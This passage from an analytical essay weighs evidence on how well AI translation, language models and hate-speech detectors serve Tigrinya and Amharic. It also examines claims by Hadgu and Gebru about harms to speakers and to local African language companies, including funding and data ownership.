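Open models, which anyone can download, are further behind. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested four of them, including a version of NLLB-200, on the same collection of sentences. All four performed very poorly when translating into Tigrinya.

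The bigger models made many mistakes in a narrower test of Tigrinya. For *Tigrinya Number Verbalization* (2026), Gaim and Tesfamariam asked six models to write out 100 numbers, dates, times and prices in words. In Tigrinya, 25 is literally "twenty-and five-and", with a suffix on both parts, but 15 has no suffix. Claude Opus 4.5 got 65 right, Gemini 3 Pro 31 and GPT-5.2 17. Any difference in spelling counted as an error, and a reader would understand many of the wrong answers. But speech software has to pronounce numbers correctly, and the free program that Gaim and Tesfamariam released does this by applying the rules directly. For a task like this, a small tool made by people who know the language works better than a general model.

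Gaim and Tesfamariam add that the companies behind these models do not officially claim to support Tigrinya. The charge of overstatement is therefore harder to make against the chatbots than against Google Translate, which lists the language.

Amharic gets more attention. Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, compared 20 language models and found that the models consistently covered only four African languages, including Amharic. Models still perform worse in Amharic than in English and most other large languages. In *AfrIFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored about 90 at checking claims in Amharic when given the evidence, against about 98 in English. In *Macaron* (2026), a reasoning test in 20 languages and dialects, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Chat both did worst in Amharic, scoring 67 percent and 50 percent respectively.

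General models also handle the Ge'ez script inefficiently. They split text into tokens using a fixed list of common character sequences. Because that list is drawn mostly from other scripts, they break Tigrinya into small pieces. *The African Language Tax* (2026) found that Tigrinya needs between 2.8 and 8.9 times as many tokens as English, depending on the model. The extra tokens make answers slower and more expensive.

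None of these 2026 tests includes Lesan, so it is unknown whether Lesan still beats Google at translating into Amharic, or whether it would beat GPT-5.4 at translating from Tigrinya. The 2021 results do not show this, because every system Lesan was compared with has since changed.

### Can languages help each other?

Google's case for shared models ought to hold for Amharic and Tigrinya. They share a script and much of their grammar, so learning one should help a model with the other. But the early gains for Tigrinya were small. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* describes a 2020 experiment in which a model trained first on languages with more data gained 1.3 BLEU points from Tigrinya into English. There is also some evidence for training on a single language. Gaim and Park report that the first language models trained only on Tigrinya, in 2021, clearly beat multilingual ones at tasks such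 as labelling parts of speech, though those multilingual models were very small by today's standards.

The most informative recent work is Meta's *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which describes translation models for more than 1,600 languages. Versions with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat a general chatbot model with 70 billion, and the researchers concluded that "specialization, not scale" may be the more reliable path. That conclusion is consistent with Hadgu's view. But these models specialise in translation, not in a single language, and they cover more languages than any earlier system. The results support the claim that a general chatbot is an inefficient way to translate, but count against the claim that each language needs its own model.

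Alastruey and colleagues also tried adapting models to particular languages. They report only average scores for one group, made up of Tigrinya, Oromo, Swahili, Lingala and Burmese. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 16.1 chrF++ when translating into these languages. Extra training on the chosen languages, plus a system that looked up similar translated sentences, raised its score to 33.2. The massively multilingual model scored 43.0 without either addition, and 47.5 after extra training on the chosen languages.

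The best result came from training a model on many languages first and then concentrating on a few. This suggests that a company like Lesan might do better by adapting a large shared model with its own carefully made data than by starting from scratch. It doesn't prove that training on the other languages helped, because the multilingual model had also been trained on more text in these five. The extra training also made translation from these languages into English worse, and only the looked-up examples improved it.

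Meta did not test the closed GPT, Gemini or Claude models, and another comparison suggests that these now translate better than older translation software. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged GPT-5.2's translations better than those of NLLB-200 in 94.8 percent of cases on average across 40 languages. But GPT-5.4 may favour the style of a related model, and its judgments are doubtful in languages it writes poorly.

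Criticism of AI, like advertising, goes out of date quickly. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, a researcher in language technology, warned that scholars who want to counter hype often understate what systems can do, sometimes by citing the failures of outdated models. Bowman argued that this makes critics less credible, which makes present harms harder to fix, and leaves people unprepared for more capable systems. *LLM Probe* (Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl, 2026) tested only small open models, some of them several years old, on Tigrinya words and grammar. Someone who took those results, or Hadgu's remarks from 2023, as a verdict on current AI might tell an aid worker not to use it to read messages in Tigrinya. The better models can now translate such messages fairly well, though the aid worker should still not trust them to write replies.

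## Who pays when a language is served badly?

Hadgu and colleagues say that inflated claims cause "material harms" to speakers and local developers. Their 2023 paper gives no example of a bad translation hurting someone, so most of the evidence about speakers comes from other people.

### What a bad translation costs

People who need a translation are usually the least able to check it. An Afghan refugee who spoke Pashto told US asylum interviewers that she had experienced an event alone. Her written application seemed to mention other people, and a judge rejected her claim over the discrepancy. A translator named Mirkhail later found that software had changed "I" to "we" in her statement. The magazine Rest of World reported the case, and Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation* quotes its account. "We" is correct English, so the sentence itself gave the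 judge no reason to suspect a mistake.

Techdirt does not name the software, so the case isn't evidence that a company's advertising led anyone to trust it. Pashto is not an African language, but the same thing could happen to a Tigrinya speaker, since translation systems make the most mistakes in languages with little training text.

Some speakers notice the problem and pay professional translators to avoid it, which a refugee may not be able to afford. Mekdes Gebrewold, who founded a consultancy in Addis Ababa, told DW in 2023 that the firm does this because Google Translate is not good enough in Amharic.

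Hadgu's own example concerns people who have no usable product at all. His parents live in Tigray and speak Tigrinya, while his young son is growing up in Berlin and will probably prefer English. In Rebernik's profile *Timnit Gebru*, Hadgu says "I don't have the means to communicate with my own grandma" because nobody designed the tools for people like her. Lesan and DAIR are exploring an "Internet for our Elders" that would work mainly through speech.

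### Hate speech in Ethiopian languages

The software that social media companies use to find hateful posts works badly in languages with little data. This mattered most during the Tigray war of 2020–2022. An article in the AI Incident Database explains that there was often too little Amharic and Tigrinya text to train a separate moderation model for each language, so moderation systems relied on models trained on many languages.

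*From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) recounts the whistleblower Frances Haugen's 2021 testimony to the US Senate that Facebook was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in Ethiopia. Haugen also reported that Facebook's hate-speech software covered only two of the country's six most spoken languages. The paper also describes how attackers killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor, after Facebook posts revealed his personal details. His killing led to a lawsuit in Kenya. Amnesty International later accused Meta of failing to act despite repeated warnings from Ethiopian groups, according to Addis Standard's *Ethiopia's online boom shadowed by rise in hate speech*.

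Little of this evidence concerns posts written in Tigrinya. An investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which Addis Standard also describes, covered Facebook's failures in Amharic, Ethiopia's main language. It is still relevant to Tigrinya speakers, who can be the targets of hate speech in any language. The evidence is connected to DAIR through Gebru rather than Hadgu. According to the MacArthur Foundation, what Gebru saw social media do to her communities during the war helped inspire both DAIR and the Huniki Federation.

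Newer research measures the problem in Tigrinya directly. In *AI models for detecting and generating hate speech*, Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2026) conclude that language models detect hate speech less well in Amharic, Afaan Oromo and Tigrinya than in English, and that Ethiopia's AI policy neglects the risk. Their earlier paper, *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (2025), gives detailed figures. For that study, they collected comments from TikTok and YouTube, had experts label them, and gave each model 1,000 comments per language, half of them hateful.

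In the three Ethiopian languages, the best model was right 53.9 percent of the time, not much better than random guessing, which would be right about half the time. In English, the models were right 66 to 90 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 432 of the 500 hateful comments in English but only 159 of the 500 in Tigrinya, where it also flagged 187 harmless ones. Mistral-7B, a small open model, found every hateful comment in Amharic, but only because it labelled almost all the comments hateful.

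In these figures, one Llama model has exactly the same results as a DeepSeek model in both Tigrinya and English, which suggests a copying error. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the other models tested were small and open, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. They also don't measure how well the platforms' own software works.

Chala tested three publicly available hate-speech detectors on 838 posts in Amharic and Afaan Oromo. Google's Perspective tool rejected every post because it supports neither language. When Chala gave it human translations into English, it found 52 of 502 hateful posts. A model trained on Amharic data from the African project AfriHate found 64 percent of the hateful Amharic posts but only 17 percent of those in Afaan Oromo, which it wasn't trained on. These results support Hadgu's view that carefully collected local data matters, though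 the better model was a multilingual one that Chala had adapted.

The detectors' mistakes create work for other people. Chala interviewed 20 Ethiopian fact-checkers and campaigners, most of them volunteers, who report and answer hateful posts. One, whom Chala calls Senait, said the work "costs time, sleep, attention, and sometimes peace of mind." Another said that Facebook's automatic translation of an Afaan Oromo post was so garbled that a reader could not tell whether the post attacked a group or defended it.

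None of this shows that exaggerated announcements caused the harm. A simpler explanation for the moderation failures is that companies ran services in languages for which they had too little data and too few checks. Exaggeration is most harmful when a court, clinic or employer has to decide whether a translation tool is good enough to use without a human translator.

### Did local companies lose funding?

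Hadgu and colleagues state as fact in their introduction that local organisations lose resources because of hype, but in their conclusion they describe reduced investment only as a "potential outcome". They give no figures and name no investor.

In *Frugal AI* (Gebru, 2026), a later interview published by the AI Now Institute, Gebru says that potential investors told small language companies to "close up shop" when a big company announced a new model. After Meta announced NLLB-200, the investors reasoned that "Facebook has solved it". Gebru also says that people at OpenAI and elsewhere warned the small companies that OpenAI would soon put them out of business, and that they would do better to supply it with data for very little money. Potential customers told the small companies to come back when they covered more languages.

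Gebru heard these stories from companies she works with, including Lesan and Ghana NLP, the organisation behind Khaya. She does not name the investors or say how much money was at stake. The stories are plausible, but they are second-hand and come from an ally of the companies.

Azunre, who founded Ghana NLP, says in GRACE's *Interview with Dr. Paul Azunre* that Meta's "really poor models" for Ghanaian languages drowned out groups like his. He says media companies had quoted him as much as $10,000 for a campaign about his work but covered Meta's release for free. Some potential investors wanted to own everything the group made in return for very little. Azunre does not say that anyone withdrew money because of Meta. He calls the presence of big technology companies "a double-edged sword" and reports that Google had given his group more than $50,000.

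In *This company is building AI for African languages*, an article reposted on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Hadgu gives other reasons why investors stay away: the small market, a lack of political support and poor internet infrastructure. Any of these could deter an investor who didn't know about NLLB-200.

Some local companies have found investors. Lelapa AI, which works on languages such as isiZulu, raised $2.5 million, according to *Lelapa brings AI talent back to Africa*. One of its backers was Jeff Dean, who had announced Google's 1,000 Languages Initiative. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* also describes "substantial increases in investment and research efforts" in the field. In August 2026, the LINGUA Africa programme selected 26 projects covering more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects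 Covering 50+ African Languages*).

Meta's announcement did not end funding for African language technology. Lesan or Khaya may still have lost an investor because of it, and a grant for a research project doesn't replace investment in a company. The best evidence would be one company's fundraising records from before and after July 2022.

### The data cycle

In the 2025 United Nations slides, Hadgu describes "a vicious cycle" in which local developers also lose control of their data. Big companies release overhyped "open" models, whose results become the standard. Local developers are then "forced to release data", and the big companies strengthen their position by reusing it.

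Good evidence supports parts of this. NLLB-200 became a common starting point. UNESCO's public Language Translator, which it launched with Meta and Hugging Face in September 2024, runs on the model, according to AI Alliance's *UNESCO Language Translator*. Meta also reused local data, including the HornMT test set and Azunre's English–Twi sentences.

The claim that developers were forced to release their data is much weaker. Azunre and colleagues published their Twi data in January 2021, well before Meta announced NLLB-200. HornMT must also have been public before the announcement, since Meta trained on it. NLLB-200 therefore cannot have forced anyone to release either collection. Hadgu presents HornMT in the same slides as an example of open science. He may mean that researchers and funders now expect developers to publish their data, but he does not explain in the slides who is forcing them.

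As noted earlier, Hadgu is wrong that Meta left HornMT uncited, but a narrower complaint would be fair. Hadgu's slides credit HornMT to Hadgu, Gebrekirstos Gebremeskel and Abel Aregawi, but Gebremeskel is not an author of the Lesan paper that Meta cited.

In the slides, Hadgu also accuses Meta of building its model on data it had no licence for, such as JW300, a collection of parallel text from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. This is a serious allegation, but he gives no evidence there that Meta trained on JW300 and does not say which terms it broke.

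### Paying contributors and pooling resources

Hadgu would start by paying the people who supply the language data, as Lesan does. The MacArthur Foundation shows a sample of Lesan's translation into Enderta, a dialect of Tigrinya that a system trained on standard written text would probably handle poorly. Hadgu told DW that because Lesan's founders and staff come from these language communities, "the financial rewards will also go directly back to them".

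It is hard to judge how well this works, because neither account gives pay rates or the share of the company that contributors own. Other local developers don't always pay. A reporter for Prospect found that a developer of Khaya worked unpaid and that volunteer Wikipedia editors had given Ghana NLP hours of recordings in Dagbani. They were glad to help their language, but local companies, like foreign ones, can depend on unpaid work.

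The Huniki Federation is meant to help small companies compete without merging. Gebru's idea was for members to share data and offer customers a single interface. A business that needed both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages could then buy them together, which would answer the complaint that each company covers too few languages. Members must source their data ethically. DAIR is also building a computing cluster to share with its peers. It estimates that the cluster would cost $400,000 once and replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year.

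Most public information about the federation comes from Gebru and the MacArthur Foundation, which has given DAIR $2.25 million since 2023. The foundation says the members' early progress is promising enough to attract prospective members and investors, but it reports no customers or revenue. It also repeats the claim that Lesan outperforms Google and Microsoft, but doesn't say how old the tests are.

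Sharing data only among members would make it harder for Meta or Google to take it. It would also keep the data from other small developers and researchers who want to check it, which is a loss for someone who learned to write software on open-source projects.

### The case for open release

Small developers can use what large companies give away. *AfriNLLB*, described in Slator's *Academia and Big Tech Building the Core Infrastructure for African Language AI*, is a set of smaller, faster translation models that researchers made from NLLB-200. They report that these models translate about as well as the original or slightly better. Whatever Meta said in its announcement, a team without the money to train a large model can start from one of these.

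Local companies also cannot cover every African language soon. There are more than 2,000, and most have no company like Lesan. Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) reports that only 0.057 percent of the pages in Common Crawl are in an African language, and that the archive recognises 28 of these languages. For a language with few speakers and little funding, the realistic choice may be between a weak shared model and nothing. Within one country, local developers can still cover more languages than big tech companies do. Khaya offers more than 30 languages, and Azunre says its coverage of Ghana is the most complete available.

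Google's WAXAL speech dataset is the strongest evidence against Hadgu's picture of big companies simply taking data. Five African organisations, including the University of Ghana and Makerere University in Uganda, led the collection between 2021 and 2024. They recorded people describing pictures, so the speech is closer to conversation than to reading aloud. In its latest version, the dataset has grown to more than 14,100 hours in 27 languages, including Tigrinya and Amharic, but only about a sixth of those hours have transcripts. In *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), the researchers say they paid local transcribers well above the average local hourly wage, though they give no figure. They also warn that the recordings may not capture every dialect.

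The data helps. Diack and colleagues used it to adapt three open speech recognisers to 19 languages. Google's Gemma 3n improved from an average of 98 errors per 100 words to 43. In Amharic, Gemma made 41, but OpenAI's Whisper still made 93 after the same kind of training, partly because it splits Ge'ez characters and often fails to reassemble them. Even with good free data, a local developer would therefore have to choose the model carefully.

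The African partners, not Google, own the WAXAL data. Diack and colleagues write that the partners kept "full ownership", and Google promised the same in *Introducing WAXAL*. An article excerpted by The Living Library calls this "a rare move toward digital sovereignty". But the dataset's Creative Commons licence lets anyone use it commercially if they give credit, so the University of Ghana can own its recordings but cannot charge Google for using them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that Gebru admires, kept much more control by refusing to license its data to an American company.

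African researchers disagree about how much the companies' involvement helps. Google's programme manager for WAXAL told Techpoint Africa that Google planned to work directly with the Masakhane African Languages Hub (*Google is expanding WAXAL beyond 21 languages*). Chenai Chair, who leads the hub, is wary of the sudden interest in African languages. In *Linguistic Diversity* (Chair, 2026), she advises people to "follow the money" and warns that better language tools could also help governments and companies surveil people. Some communities do not want their languages digitised at all, and Chair thinks developers should respect that. But she praises a project in which Google and the University of Ghana recorded people whose speech differs from the standard.

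Chair also asks whether the people who provide the data are "the ones actually building the technologies". Some African researchers are building them with WAXAL. Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Africa, have adapted speech recognition to 19 African languages in *WaxalNet*.
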